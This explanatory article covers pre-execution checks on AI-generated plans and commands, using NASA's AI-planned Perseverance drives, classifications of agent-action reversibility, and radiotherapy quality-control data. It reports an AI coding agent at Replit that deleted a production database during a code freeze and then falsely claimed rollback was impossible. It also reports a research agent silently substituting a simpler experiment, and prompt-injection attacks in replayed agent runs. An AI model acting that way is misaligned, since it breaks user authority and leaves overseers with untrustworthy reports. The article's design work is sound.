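# Independent checks before irreversible steps: gating AI-generated designs and control commands

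## How a check before execution works

In an independent check before execution, something other than the AI system examines a design, plan or command that the system wrote, and no person or machine carries it out until it passes. The output might be a drive plan for a rover, a switching command for a power grid, a laboratory protocol or a chip layout. The check matters most when a mistake can't be undone, because finding an error after the reaction has run or the chip has left the factory is too late to prevent the loss.

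Checks before execution are older than the AI systems. NASA's Mars rover team already simulated its human drivers' plans, and in December 2025 it checked AI-written plans the same way.

### The Perseverance drives

On 8 and 10 December 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover followed routes on Mars that Claude, an AI model from Anthropic, had planned. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which operates the rover, led the demonstration. According to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), these were the first drives on another world planned by AI.

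Drivers on Earth cannot steer a Mars rover in real time. A signal takes about twenty minutes to arrive, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, so the rover will already have acted on one instruction by the time the next reaches it. Human drivers therefore study the terrain in advance and set waypoints, fixed locations usually no more than 100 metres apart where the rover takes up new instructions. They send the whole plan and see the result later. The work is slow, and few people can do it. *Results from the First Year and a Half of Mars 2020* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2023), an account by members of the rover team, reports that training a new planner takes about a year of half-time work. Anthropic reports that JPL's engineers estimate Claude would halve the planning time, but it gives no measurements to support the estimate.

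The engineers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and gave Claude data and experience from years of driving the rover. Claude's information about the terrain came from images taken by HiRISE, a high-resolution camera on an orbiting spacecraft, and from slope data in digital elevation models. *Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2025) gives the resolution of the HiRISE images as 25 centimetres at best, so they don't show anything much smaller.

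Claude used this material to identify bedrock, outcrops, boulder fields and sand ripples, and joined ten-metre segments into a path. It then criticised its own waypoints and revised them. Finally, it wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, an XML-based language that dates from the earlier Mars Exploration Rover mission.

Before sending the commands, JPL ran them through a virtual replica of the rover and verified over 500,000 telemetry variables. Those were probably not 500,000 separate tests. JPL's release does not name the simulator, but the team's everyday one is SSim (Surface Simulation), which Verma and colleagues described in 2023 and which JPL's *Mars 2020 RSVP (Robot Sequencing and Visualization Platform)* (2025) still lists among the rover's operating tools. SSim takes in the command sequences, a map of terrain heights, the starting position of the rover's moving parts, and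 the settings and stored values that the rover last sent to Earth. It runs the rover's real flight software on these inputs and returns the messages that the software would issue and the series of positions that the rover would pass through. The stored values alone contain several hundred thousand variables. If SSim is the replica, then much of the 500,000 figure describes the rover's condition at the start of the drive, which a faithful simulation needs, and not the number of hazards checked.

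The two organisations also describe the purpose of the run differently. JPL said it aimed to make sure the instructions were fully compatible with the flight software, while Anthropic writes of checking the rover's projected positions and predicting hazards along the route. A simulator of this type can do both, but it can predict positions and hazards only as well as its terrain map allows.

JPL's engineers then reviewed the plans and made what Anthropic calls minor changes. Anthropic describes one, at a narrow corridor with sand ripples on either side. The rover's ground-level images, which Claude had not seen, showed the ripples more clearly than the orbital images did, and the drivers split the route more precisely there. This seems inconsistent with JPL's release, which says the AI used the same imagery and data that human planners rely on and, in its summary, describes a route made without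 the input of human route planners. Anthropic's version is more specific, and the annotated map in NASA's *Mapping Perseverance’s Route With AI* supports it. The map attributes the opening stretch of the 10 December drive to the human drivers, who had rover images of the ground ahead.

Neither organisation says in its account whether the drivers simulated the plan again after editing it. They may well have done so routinely, since Verma and colleagues report an average of about 60 SSim runs per planning day, each taking around 20 seconds. Repeating the simulation matters because any edit made after the last check goes unchecked, whether a person or an AI makes it.

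The team sent the commands on the days of the drives. Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December. The second drive took two and a half hours, and on NASA's map its track stays very close to the planned one.

### The parts of a gate

The *proposer* is the AI system that produces the design, plan or command, in this case Claude. The *checker* is whatever judges the proposal: a rule, a solver, a simulator, another model or a person. JPL used two checkers, the simulator and the drivers, which had different information. A *gate* is a check that an output must pass before anyone can carry it out. Claude's review of its own waypoints was not a gate because it could not block them, and a model that misreads a ripple when it draws the route may well misread it again when it reviews the route.

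JPL's replica is a *digital twin*, a simulated copy of a real machine or plant, set to its current state, on which operators can try a command. Matching the current state takes work. A generic model of the Perseverance rover would miss any settings the team had recently changed, so the mission built a separate tool to extract those settings from the rover's memory and load them into the simulator.

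The *commit point* is the moment after which nobody can prevent an action's effect. For the rover drivers at JPL, it came when they sent the commands. The rover could still stop itself, but the drivers could no longer intervene in that drive. A gate only works if it comes before this point. Actions differ a good deal in how far they can be undone afterward; a rover, for example, can often back out of a bad spot.

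A gate can fail in two ways. One is a *false pass*, in which it lets a bad output through. Neither AI-planned drive produced an obvious false pass, but some of the rover's earlier drives, planned by humans, may have. On sol 548 of the mission (a sol is a Martian day), Perseverance set out on a 200-metre drive but stopped after 20 metres because its wheels were slipping by 65.5 per cent on a sandy ripple, above the planners' limit of 60 per cent. The planners had good reason to expect no trouble, since the rover had crossed the same spot four months earlier with much less slip. A map of terrain heights shows the shape of the ground but gives little information about its grip. *Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026) identifies the same gap in the rover's onboard navigation, which finds geometrically safe paths but does not fully capture slippage. The paper's remedy is to learn from about 500 sols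 of the rover's own driving data.

If a check passes an unsafe command, the result can range from a lost afternoon to a lost machine. Around sol 896, Perseverance's wheels jammed against rocks with only a small tip above the surface. One of those stalls, and several later ones, caused a brake to close while its motor was still turning too fast. Such stops wear the hardware, and the mission allows each mobility motor only five in its lifetime. One steering motor had three in 156 sols. In 2009 an older rover, Spirit, drove into a sand trap and never got out.

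A *false block* is a good output that the gate stops or delays. The closest example here comes from Autonav, the Perseverance rover's self-driving software, which is an onboard planner rather than a gate but can err in the same way. In March 2024 the rover entered cluttered ground where Autonav, on its conservative settings, repeatedly found no safe path and ended the drive. Human planners took over and brought the rover through. Verma and colleagues reported in 2025 that this took two months, at an average of about 43 metres per drive, compared with about 130 for Autonav drives generally. Passable routes therefore existed, and Autonav had been rejecting at least some of them. This caused no damage but delayed the mission.

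Loosening a limit reduces false stops but allows more false passes, and it isn't always clear which error has occurred. After the stop on sol 548, the team raised the slip limit to 90 per cent and tried again, but a second limit, on average slip, halted that attempt. On the third try, with new values for all the slip settings, the rover crossed the ripple at a peak slip of 78 per cent and went on to drive 237 metres in all. The first plan could be called a false pass, since the rover ran into sand that nobody had foreseen, or the 60 per cent limit could be called too strict, since the ripple turned out to be crossable. The planners learned that it was crossable only by stopping and looking at the data between attempts.

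### Testing, monitoring and auditing

A gate checks one output before anyone acts on it. People easily confuse it with other safeguards, all of which the rover team also uses.

Testing before deployment evaluates a system in general by trying it on many sample inputs. JPL's engineers, for instance, run random command sequences through SSim to see whether the flight software crashes, and have found tens of fatal bugs before the rover could run into them. Testing might show that a planner is right 99 times in 100, which is an excellent reason to use it, but it can't show whether tomorrow's plan is wrong.

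Monitoring happens during the run, after the commit point. While Perseverance moves, its flight software checks for dozens of possible faults eight times a second, and for several others about once per metre. The slip limit that ended the drive on sol 548 is part of this monitoring. Monitoring can detect conditions that no simulation contained, such as the sand's actual grip, but only after the wheels are in the sand. Planners adjust the limits on tilt and suspension angle for each drive, partly based on the simulation results. On 10 December the self-driving software could choose paths only inside "keep-in zones" on the map, and JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows the options it evaluated from moment to moment.

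Auditing happens after execution. A separate group on the rover team reads the data that the rover returns and works out what happened. When a software error forced a reboot in the middle of a drive on sol 390, the team traced the error to a message that had arrived at an unexpected time, and changed its command templates so that no later plan would trigger the same fault. The audit came too late to help the sol 390 drive, but it benefited every drive after that. An audit can help in this way only if the rover is still able to drive after the first failure.

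### How much two drives can show

The December drives show that a team can put an AI's proposals through an existing check and get a usable plan. They are weak evidence for anything beyond that.

Two drives without a fault are too few to distinguish a good planner from a mediocre one. In the rover's first 562 sols, with human planners, 15 of 169 drives (about 9 per cent) ended in an unexpected fault. If each drive fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of two clean drives in a row is (1 − *p*)². That is 83 per cent at the human planners' fault rate and 68 per cent at twice that rate. Even a planner whose routes failed 78 per cent of the time would manage two clean drives about once in twenty tries.

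It is also hard to say who or what was responsible for the success. Engineers chose Claude's inputs, corrected the route and set the opening stretch of the second drive themselves, and the self-driving software picked the exact path between waypoints. People supervised the whole process.

The demonstration didn't compare checked plans with unchecked ones. Nobody drove the route as Claude first wrote it, so nobody knows whether the uncorrected passage between the ripples would have trapped a wheel or made no difference. No mission would send unchecked plans to a rover just to have a control group, nor should it. Some counts would be easier to collect and would still help: how many drafts the simulator rejected, how many the drivers changed, and how many of those changes fixed a route that would otherwise have failed. JPL's release and Anthropic's account include no such counts, and both organisations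 have a stake in the demonstration going well.

JPL also already had most of what its gate needed. The simulator and the drivers were in place, and the twenty-minute delay made the commit point obvious. Someone who wants to put a gate in front of a power grid, a chemistry robot or a chip factory has to build those things or find substitutes, and faces three questions. Where in the pipeline should the check sit, so that it sees the final output and can still stop it? Should the check be a rule, a simulator, a second model, a person, or a mixture whose members don't all miss the same errors? How much should a given output be checked, when every check takes time and will sometimes stop a plan that was fine?

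## Which actions can be undone and which cannot

Anyone deciding where to put a gate needs to know which actions can't be undone, and the name of the command usually isn't enough to tell. Reversibility also depends on the setting. For example, deleting a file is permanent only if there is no other copy. Some actions can be undone completely, while others have effects that remain after they are reversed, such as a fee or the fact that someone has already read a message.

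### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, SaaStr founder Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's AI coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, which barred the agent from changing anything without his permission, but it deleted the live database. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. On 19 July Lemkin posted that the rollback had worked, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025). A Replit spokesperson, quoted in IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, said the agent had hallucinated the answer. The Stack pointed out that Replit's public quick-start guide already described a rollback that included database changes.

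A proposer's opinion on whether its own action can be undone is therefore poor evidence. Here the agent was too pessimistic, which caused alarm but no further loss of data. The opposite error would be worse, because an agent that wrongly expects a rollback to work has a reason to go ahead.

Although the recovery succeeded and the application was only a demo, Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*. At the time, Replit used one database for preview, testing and production. The company responded by separating development databases from production ones, so that an agent working on a development database could not delete a production one.

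The separation also changed which recovery method applies. According to Replit's current documentation, rolling back to a checkpoint never changes the production database. A separate tool can restore that database, by default to any second in the past seven days. Users can shorten that window to six hours or switch the tool off. A deletion might therefore become permanent once the window has passed, unless someone keeps separate backups.

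### Five classes and three requirements

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort the actions of AI agents into five Reversibility Classes. In their scheme, an action can be undone exactly only if a full record of the prior state exists, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action. The party responsible must also already have the authority to write that state back without anyone else's help, and nobody outside can have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

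An audit log may satisfy only the first requirement. A list of the old values is little use to someone who lacks permission to edit the records. Lemkin's database met the first two requirements but may not have met the third, because any visitor who opened the application while the database was empty would have seen the change.

| Class | What undoing the action takes | Default policy | Example from the authors' registry |
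|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, since the action changes nothing | Act | Running a read-only database query |
| R1, restorable | All three requirements hold | Act, then notify | Saving a commit in Git, a version-control program |
| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a bounded cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget | Creating a database table |
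| R3, hard to recover | A human, an outside process or unbounded effort | Ask every time | Closing a browser tab |
| R4, irreversible | No action can recall or compensate for the effect | Never act without explicit authorisation | Running a database write |

R3 also includes changes to access rights, credentials, availability and physical state. If an action has several effects, the worst one determines its class. An action that the software doesn't recognise counts as R4.

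An action's class can depend on its setting. A database write is R4 by default because the database commits the change before anyone can cancel it. The same write can count as R1 if the operator arranges to save the old values first and the software confirms the save before writing. If the save fails, the write goes back to R4. No such arrangement can lower the class of a disclosure.

### The cost of undoing an action already taken

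R2 is the class for *compensation*, a later action that offsets an effect without restoring the prior state. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, give the example of cancelling a booked ticket for a fee. They study what happens when a user changes their mind while an agent is partway through a task, and they use four classes:

- *Idempotent* actions, such as reading a file, change nothing in the world. (The label is a little loose. In ordinary usage an operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once, and deleting a file passes that test.)
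- *Reversible* actions have an exact inverse, as when an agent creates a file that it can then delete.
- *Compensable* actions have no exact inverse, but a further action can make the result acceptable.
- *Irreversible* actions have no compensation, or only one whose cost is prohibitive.

These correspond roughly to R0, R1, R2 and R4. R3 has no counterpart because an action that only an administrator can reverse would count as either compensable or irreversible, depending on how much effort is considered acceptable. The two schemes disagree more sharply about actions that affect other people. Zhai and colleagues treat a sent email as compensable because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi put deliberate delivery to an outsider in R4 because a correction doesn't make the recipient forget the first message. Their classification is safer, but a gate that used it would also stop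 a lot of routine email.

Zhai and colleagues argue that a better planner cannot make an action easier to undo once it has been taken. Suppose an agent has carried out an action *a*, and the user's new instruction conflicts with it. If *a* changed nothing, there is nothing to undo. If *a* has an exact inverse, the agent can run it, usually with few resources. If *a* is only compensable, the agent has to run a compensation, which by definition uses some resources. If *a* is irreversible, no later sequence of actions can fully satisfy the new instruction. For example, even a better model cannot remove a sent email from the recipient's inbox.

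The proof is short because the definitions contain most of the conclusion, and it shows less than the paper claims. It establishes that compensation costs something, but not that the amount is fixed. A good planner may find a cheaper remedy than a bad planner would, such as moving a ticket to another date instead of cancelling it. Once the action is done, though, no planner can reduce the cost below some minimum. Before then, a planner can do a great deal to avoid that cost, for instance by waiting to book until the user has confirmed the dates.

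Their experiments illustrate why it helps to know about a change early. They ran agents on simulated event-planning, travel and publishing tasks, and in each case the user's change of mind contradicted a compensable action the agent had already taken. In the main set of 1,008 runs, an agent that rolled back only to the earliest conflict scored 3.07 out of 5. An agent that undid everything and started again scored 3.17, but it discarded about 11 completed actions per run, compared with fewer than one for the selective rollback. An agent that knew about the change from the start scored 3.79. An AI judge assigned the scores and the tools were simulated, so the gap only roughly indicates how much late notice would reduce performance in practice.

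### Testing the classes

Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools that AI agents can use through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to software. They put 333 in R0 (changes nothing), 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4 (irreversible). By these labels, more than half of the 203 tools that change anything are irreversible. The labels are drafts, however, and the counts don't measure how often agents take irreversible actions in practice.

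The labels are uncertain. Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148 of them. Of those ratings, 75 matched the registry, 67 were higher and six were lower. The check was not independent, because Sufi is one of the two authors and approved an AI system's suggestions in batches for 139 of the ratings. The sample also included every tool in the two smallest classes, where agreement was poor, so weighting each class by its share of the registry would raise the match from 51 to about 74 per cent.

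The pattern of disagreement is more worrying than the total. The review kept only one of the 31 tools in R1, the class in which an agent may act first and notify someone later. It moved 15 to R2, ten to R3 and five to R4. Many of the differences resulted from assumptions about who might see the change or who could carry out the recovery. A registry of tools can't contain that information because it depends on the deployment.

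The paper also replays 2,158 recorded agent runs to see where a gate based on its classes would have asked for approval. In 949 of the runs, an attacker had planted instructions in material that the agent read. The attack succeeded in 47 of these, and 29 of the successes could be traced to a particular action. A simple rule that asks for approval before any write would have stopped 18 of the 29, while the paper's gate would have stopped all of them. The additional 11 all depend on the gate's assumption that visiting a web page may leak data once the agent has read some. Such a visit looks like reading, but the request can carry information out.

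In the 1,209 runs without an attack, the gate would have asked for approval 1,904 times and the simple rule 1,895 times, so the classes didn't reduce interruptions. The recordings all came from one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the benchmark's tools were not those in the registry, so their classes had to be assigned separately. The gate was only replayed on these recordings and didn't stop any actions. A replay can't show what an agent would have done after a refusal, or whether a person would have approved the request anyway.

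The recovery experiments are small but more informative because they tested attempts to undo changes. In one, an agent edited a file and a second writer then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the copy saved before the agent's edit brought back the original text but erased the second writer's work in all four test files. A three-way merge, which compares the saved copy with both later versions, removed the agent's edit and kept the second writer's. When the two edits affected the same line, the merge stopped and left the file unchanged.

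Other tools had the same problem. In Git, a command that steps back by one commit removed a colleague's later commit and left the agent's in place. In a database, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had since added to it. The database then matched its original state exactly, so the recovery would have passed a check that only compared before and after. These cases were chosen to expose weaknesses, and the edits always came one after another, so the results don't show how often recovery fails in general.

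Restoring data may need its own gate. Replit's production recovery tool replaces the live data with an older version. According to its documentation, users can then restore a still earlier version but cannot return to a later one. Someone who chooses the wrong restore point in a panic could make the original data loss worse.

### Searching for an undo before acting

In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) built a gate that tries to find a way to undo a change before it lets an agent make it. For each area of work, such as airline bookings, a person first writes a table of the steps that would reverse or offset each tool's effects. The software also keeps a record of the current bookings, which it rebuilds at every turn from the database rather than from the agent's description.

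When the agent proposes a call, the software looks up the steps that would undo it and checks whether their conditions currently hold. It scores each step from 0 to 1. An exact inverse scores *w*, the table author's confidence in the entry. A compensating step scores *w*(1 − *l*), where *l* is a weight for the loss it leaves, such as a cancellation fee. A call that uses up something irreplaceable, or sends something to an outsider, scores zero. The whole sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the gate refuses anything below 0.80. A plan whose steps scored 0.99 and 0.81 would pass, but adding a step that emails a certificate to an outsider would reduce its score to zero.

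Kang and colleagues class rebooking a cancelled flight as compensation rather than an exact inverse, because the new booking has a different reservation number and the old state is not restored. Their airline table contains no exact inverses.

The gate was tested with six models in three simulated customer-service settings. Average task reward, a measure of how often the agent completed its task correctly, rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and setting. On airline tasks, four models improved by 0.11 to 0.18, while the two that had done best without the gate got worse. In retail, five of the six got worse. The gate often refused returns and exchanges there, which customers can have good reasons to want.

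Kang and colleagues' experiment doesn't show that searching for an inverse added anything. When they counted only exact inverses, the airline gate refused nearly every change because the table had none, yet the model they tested gained 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. Most of the benefit could therefore have come from refusing more often. Task reward also doesn't measure prevented harm. The software never runs the undo sequence, even in simulation, so a passing score means only that the table contains a way back. If the table's author forgot that a tool also notifies a customer, the result could be a false pass.

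### Four hard cases

Deleting a public message a minute after posting it may return the server to its earlier state, but anyone who read the message still knows what it said, so Waghmare and Sufi put the posting in R4. The message may be deleted before anyone reads it, but a gate has to allow or block the posting beforehand, when there is no way to know whether that will happen.

Payments are less clear-cut. If an agent charges a customer twice, a refund returns the money, but both transactions stay on the statement and the customer has less to spend until the refund arrives. If a rent payment bounces in the meantime, the refund doesn't cover the resulting loss. R2 applies only if such effects have a known limit, and being able to issue a refund doesn't establish one. A refund that the agent should never have paid is harder to reverse, because the company may need the recipient to send the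 money back.

Whether an action can be undone can also change over time. In *MemTX*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a system that holds back irreversible calls until the information behind them is confirmed. If that information later proves wrong, the system records a compensation for each reversible action that relied on it and lists the irreversible ones as leaked. They acknowledge that a fixed label for each tool can't show that a refund becomes harder to reverse once it settles. A company might be able to cancel the refund in the morning but have to ask for the money back by evening.

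An operator who has heated a chemical reactor can restore its temperature by turning the heater down. If the vessel contained only water, little else has changed, but if the heat started a reaction, cooling won't bring back the starting materials. Even a complete log of earlier readings can't restore them the way a database backup can restore data. By the table's definitions, heating is at least R3, and it is R4 if it ruins a batch that nobody can replace. The operator can still stop while the vessel is warming and the reaction hasn't begun, so the commit point for the batch may come some time after the command, and its timing depends on the chemistry.

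A factory can't turn a fabricated chip back into a blank wafer, but the company can compensate by correcting the design and paying for another production run. Fabrication could count as R2 because the factory can quote a price for that run, although the rule about physical changes points to R3. The label probably matters less than the cost, since R2 can cover both a small cancellation fee and a second production run, as long as someone knows the cost in advance. Once the faulty chips are inside products that people own, R2 no longer fits, because the remedy also needs the owners' cooperation.

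### Reversibility and severity

How much harm an action does is separate from how easily someone can undo it. An operator who cuts the power to a hospital by mistake can restore it within a minute by closing the same switch, but a patient on a ventilator may die in that time. Waghmare and Sufi note more generally that people can suffer serious harm before any compensation arrives, and they don't offer their classes as a substitute for judging severity.

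A power cut that kills a patient is irreversible if its class has to cover every consequence. But by that standard almost no serious harm would count as reversible, and the classes would add little to a measure of severity. The classes are useful only if whoever assigns them states what they cover, which in this example could be the switch, the power supply or the patients.

Irreversible actions can also be trivial. An agent can't take back an email it sends a supplier to confirm a meeting, but nobody will mind. A strict R4 policy would still require a person to authorise that email. People who must approve hundreds of such messages are likely to stop reading them, which makes them more likely to approve a dangerous one.

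In the replay, a rule that required approval only for high-severity calls would have stopped nine of the 29 attack actions, while the gate based on reversibility would have stopped all 29. The severity rule would have led to fewer approval requests in the runs without an attack, 1,087 compared with 1,904. A team that sorts its outputs into consequence tiers, by how much harm a mistake would do, still needs to know which mistakes it could repair and how quickly. For the hospital, the speed of repair matters more than the fact that the switch works in both directions.

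## Where in the pipeline the check belongs

Whether a check runs before or after the commit point affects its value, even if it finds the same errors. How much the timing matters depends mostly on whether anyone can still undo the action.

### One check in two positions

Suppose an AI system writes designs and 1 per cent of them contain a serious error. Carrying out a design with such an error costs $1,000,000. A check costs $500 per design and finds 90 per cent of the errors, and correcting a design before anyone carries it out costs $5,000. These figures are invented to illustrate how the costs vary. The table gives the average cost per design.

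| Arrangement | Checking | Correcting or reversing | Remaining losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | $0 | $0 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Check before the commit point | $500 | $45 | $1,000 | $1,545 |
| Check afterwards, nothing reversible | $500 | $0 | $10,000 | $10,500 |
| Check afterwards, reversal costs $20,000 | $500 | $180 | $1,000 | $1,680 |

If nobody can undo the action, checking afterwards is worse than not checking, since the company pays $500 to learn about a loss it can't prevent. The knowledge may still help with the next design, as the audit of the sol 390 fault helped later rover drives. If the company can reverse a bad design for $20,000, including redoing the work, checking afterwards is nearly as good as checking first.

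Checking before the commit point rather than after it saves *p* × *d* × (*u* − *r*) per design, where *p* is the error rate, *d* is the share of errors that the check finds, *r* is the cost of correcting an error beforehand and *u* is the cost of an error found afterwards. If reversal costs $20,000, the saving is $135. If nothing is reversible, *u* is the full $1,000,000 and the saving is $8,955, so the position of the check matters most where a step can't be undone.

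The calculation leaves out the cost of delay. A check before the commit point makes every design wait, including the good ones. If waiting costs more than $135 per design and acting on a bad one can be undone, acting first and checking later is cheaper.

The comparison also assumes that the check works equally well before and after the action, but a later check often has more evidence to use. The Perseverance rover's wheels, for example, measured the sand's grip in a way no simulation could. If the later check found 99 per cent of errors instead of 90, the reversible case would cost only $798 per design, about half the cost of checking beforehand. This holds only if someone reverses the error before it does harm. For an irreversible action, even a perfect check afterwards leaves the cost at $10,500.

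### The value of waiting

A gate delays a decision so that someone can learn more before making it. In the 1970s economists worked out when delay is worthwhile for decisions such as building on undeveloped land. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) showed that a developer who can't restore the land should count the loss of later choices as a cost of building. *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) found that people who replace each uncertain quantity with its average will choose the irreversible option too often. Neither result assumes that the decision-maker dislikes risk.

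For example, suppose a company can order a small run of chips today. It will gain $100,000 if the design is sound and lose $300,000 if it is flawed, and the chance of a flaw is 20 per cent, so ordering today gains $20,000 on average. A simulation that finishes tomorrow will show for certain whether the design is flawed, and a day's delay costs $5,000. If the company waits and orders only if the design is sound, its average gain is 0.8 × $100,000 − $5,000, or $75,000, which is $55,000 more than if it orders today.

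The result depends on the order being final. If the factory accepted cancellations until the next day for $10,000, the company should order immediately. It would cancel one order in five, and its average gain would be $78,000.

Waiting must also provide information to be worthwhile. If the simulation doesn't model the part of the chip that might be flawed, the company pays for the delay and learns nothing, and its average gain falls to $15,000. An approval request that sits in a queue until someone clicks "yes" without reading it also adds delay without providing information.

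Finally, the delay must not do irreversible harm itself. If a power line is overheating, an operator who waits for a better forecast may lose the line. Both acting and waiting are then irreversible, so irreversibility is no longer a reason to wait. The operator has to compare the two losses, preferably using limits worked out before the emergency.

### Checks at every stage or one at the end

An AI-written design usually passes through several stages. A model turns a request into a plan and the plan into detailed commands, then other software converts the commands into the format the machine accepts. A team could check each stage or only the final commands.

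An early check catches mistakes while they are cheap to fix, but it can't catch those that enter later. Suppose half of the errors in the example enter before an early check and half after it. The early check also costs $500 and finds 90 per cent of the errors already present, and correcting them at that stage costs only $500. With the early check alone, the average cost per design is about $6,000, compared with $1,545 for the final check alone, because half the errors enter after the early check.

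Using both checks costs $1,577 if they miss errors independently, slightly more than the final check alone. If the final check misses every early error that the first one missed, the total rises to $2,025. At a 1 per cent error rate, a second $500 check doesn't pay for itself. At 10 per cent it does if the checks are independent, because both together cost about $6,800 per design, compared with $10,950 for the final check alone.

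Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) made the classic case for a final check in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, a paper about computer networks. Their example is a program that copies a file from one computer's disk to another's. The network can check every packet on every link, but the file may still be damaged while a computer reads it from the disk, copies it in memory or writes it at the other end. Only a comparison of the finished copy with the original covers all of these steps. Checks along the way reduce how often the program has to resend the whole file, but they can't replace the final one.

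In one example, a network at MIT checked packets on each link. A machine that passed data between networks developed a fault and occasionally swapped two bytes while copying data inside its memory, where no link check applied. The errors corrupted parts of an operating system's source code, and the owners had to repair the files by comparing them with old printed listings.

Checking a file transfer is easier than checking a design. A file-transfer program can compare the copy with the original, but a design gate has only a specification or someone's intention to compare against. The program can also check after the transfer and try again if the copy is wrong. An irreversible action can't be retried, so its end-to-end check has to come at the last moment before the commit point and examine the exact commands that the machine will receive.

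AI agents can introduce errors after the planning stage. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to have AI agents carry out machine-learning research from idea to finished paper. In one, the plan called for a particular combination of two existing methods, but the coding agent replaced it with a simpler method when training was running into time limits with only 1 per cent of its steps complete. A reviewer could have rightly approved the plan, but the agent then ran a different experiment.

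Many errors start early. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents to find the first fault that led to each failure. The median fault occurred 18 per cent of the way through the run. In 72 per cent of the runs, evidence against the mistake appeared before the failure, but in most of those no agent acted on it. This suggests that an early check could prevent a lot of wasted work.

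Checking only the plan would miss most of the faults that Wang and colleagues studied. By their classification, at most 37 of the 95 faults arose while the agents were defining the task or deciding what to do. The other 58 arose while the agents were carrying out steps, interpreting results or doing later work. The study looked only at failures and picked the earliest fault in each, which pulls the median towards the start. An AI model did the annotation, and in 37 of the 88 runs that also have human labels, it placed the fault earlier than the step people had marked as decisive.

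### What radiotherapy clinics found

Radiotherapy offers better evidence because clinics have used several layers of checks for decades and have recorded what went wrong. Doctors outline the tumour on a scan and prescribe a dose, and planners design the beams. A machine then delivers the radiation, usually over many sessions, and nobody can undo a delivered dose.

In *Quality control quantification (QCQ)* (2012), Ford, Terezakis and colleagues examined 4,407 incidents reported by staff at two clinics. None harmed a patient, but 292 could have caused serious harm. The researchers worked out which of 15 common checks could have detected each of these 292 incidents and 30 less serious ones. They had published preliminary figures, covering 250 near misses and 13 checks, in a conference abstract, *A Quantification of the Effectiveness of Standard QA Measures at Preventing Errors* (2011).

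| Check | Could have detected, 2011 abstract | Could have detected, 2012 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Physicist's review of the plan before treatment | no figure | 63% |
| Port films (images taken with the treatment beam) | 53% | under 50% |
| Measuring the radiation that comes through the patient | 83% | under 50% |
| Test run of the machine without a patient | close to 0% | adds little |
| Each of the other checks | mostly under 50% | under 50% |
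| Best combination | no figure | 97%, with seven checks |

The figure for measuring radiation during treatment fell sharply between the two publications, and the abstracts don't explain why. The 2012 results are probably the better guide because they come from the full, peer-reviewed study. In those results, no single check came close to the 90 per cent assumed in the cost example. The best one could have missed 37 per cent of the serious incidents. Seven together would have missed 3 per cent, and using more than seven didn't help.

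The test run did poorly even though it takes a lot of staff time, which shows that the effort a check requires is a poor guide to its value. Staff run the machine at its programmed strength with no patient present, according to Medical Xpress's *Combination of existing safety checks could greatly reduce radiotherapy errors* (2011). This can show whether the machine delivers the plan it was given, but a plan with the wrong dose will pass if the machine delivers it correctly. The 2011 abstract also reports that some errors entered after the test run, when only a measurement during treatment could have found them. That measurement comes too late for the session in progress, but it can protect the patient in later ones.

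Ford and colleagues counted the errors that each check could have detected, but people detect fewer in practice. In *The effectiveness of pretreatment physics plan review for detecting errors*, Gopan, Zeng and colleagues (2016) examined 522 potentially severe near misses at one institution. Almost a third of these (166) arose after the physicist's review, so the review could not have caught them.

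The review detected or could have detected 180 of the 356 earlier errors. Of those 180, 125 went through the review, and the physicists caught 47 of the 125, or 38 per cent. If the check in the cost example found only 38 per cent of errors, the cost per design would rise from $1,545 to $6,719.

The true detection rate may be somewhat higher, because physicists who fix a mistake during a routine review don't always file a report, and the database may be missing some of the errors they caught. *Development and validation of a checklist*, a paper on reviewing automatically generated treatment plans, cites a later experiment by Gopan's group that avoids this problem. The researchers planted a known number of errors in mock charts, and the physicists caught 67 per cent. The physicists may have been more alert than usual because they knew they were being studied. In the checklist paper's own test,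 using a checklist raised the detection rate. The reviewers strongly disliked the first version because it was too long, and a much shorter one helped about as much.

A more recent paper, *Assessing initial plan check efficacy using TG 275 failure modes* (Riegel, Polvorosa and colleagues, 2022), describes another department, which used to discuss new cases at a weekly meeting. Treatment had already begun by then, and the discussion rarely changed it. In 2012 the department replaced this with a daily meeting before planning starts, and over time found that 28 per cent of cases needed some modification. With the example's figures, correcting a problem early saves $4,500, so at that rate an early check saves an average of $1,260 per case and costs $500.

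The department also added a physicist's review before the doctor's and kept the physicists' final plan check. Previously, physicists often sent plans back for technical faults after the doctor had approved them, and the doctor then had to review the corrected plans too.

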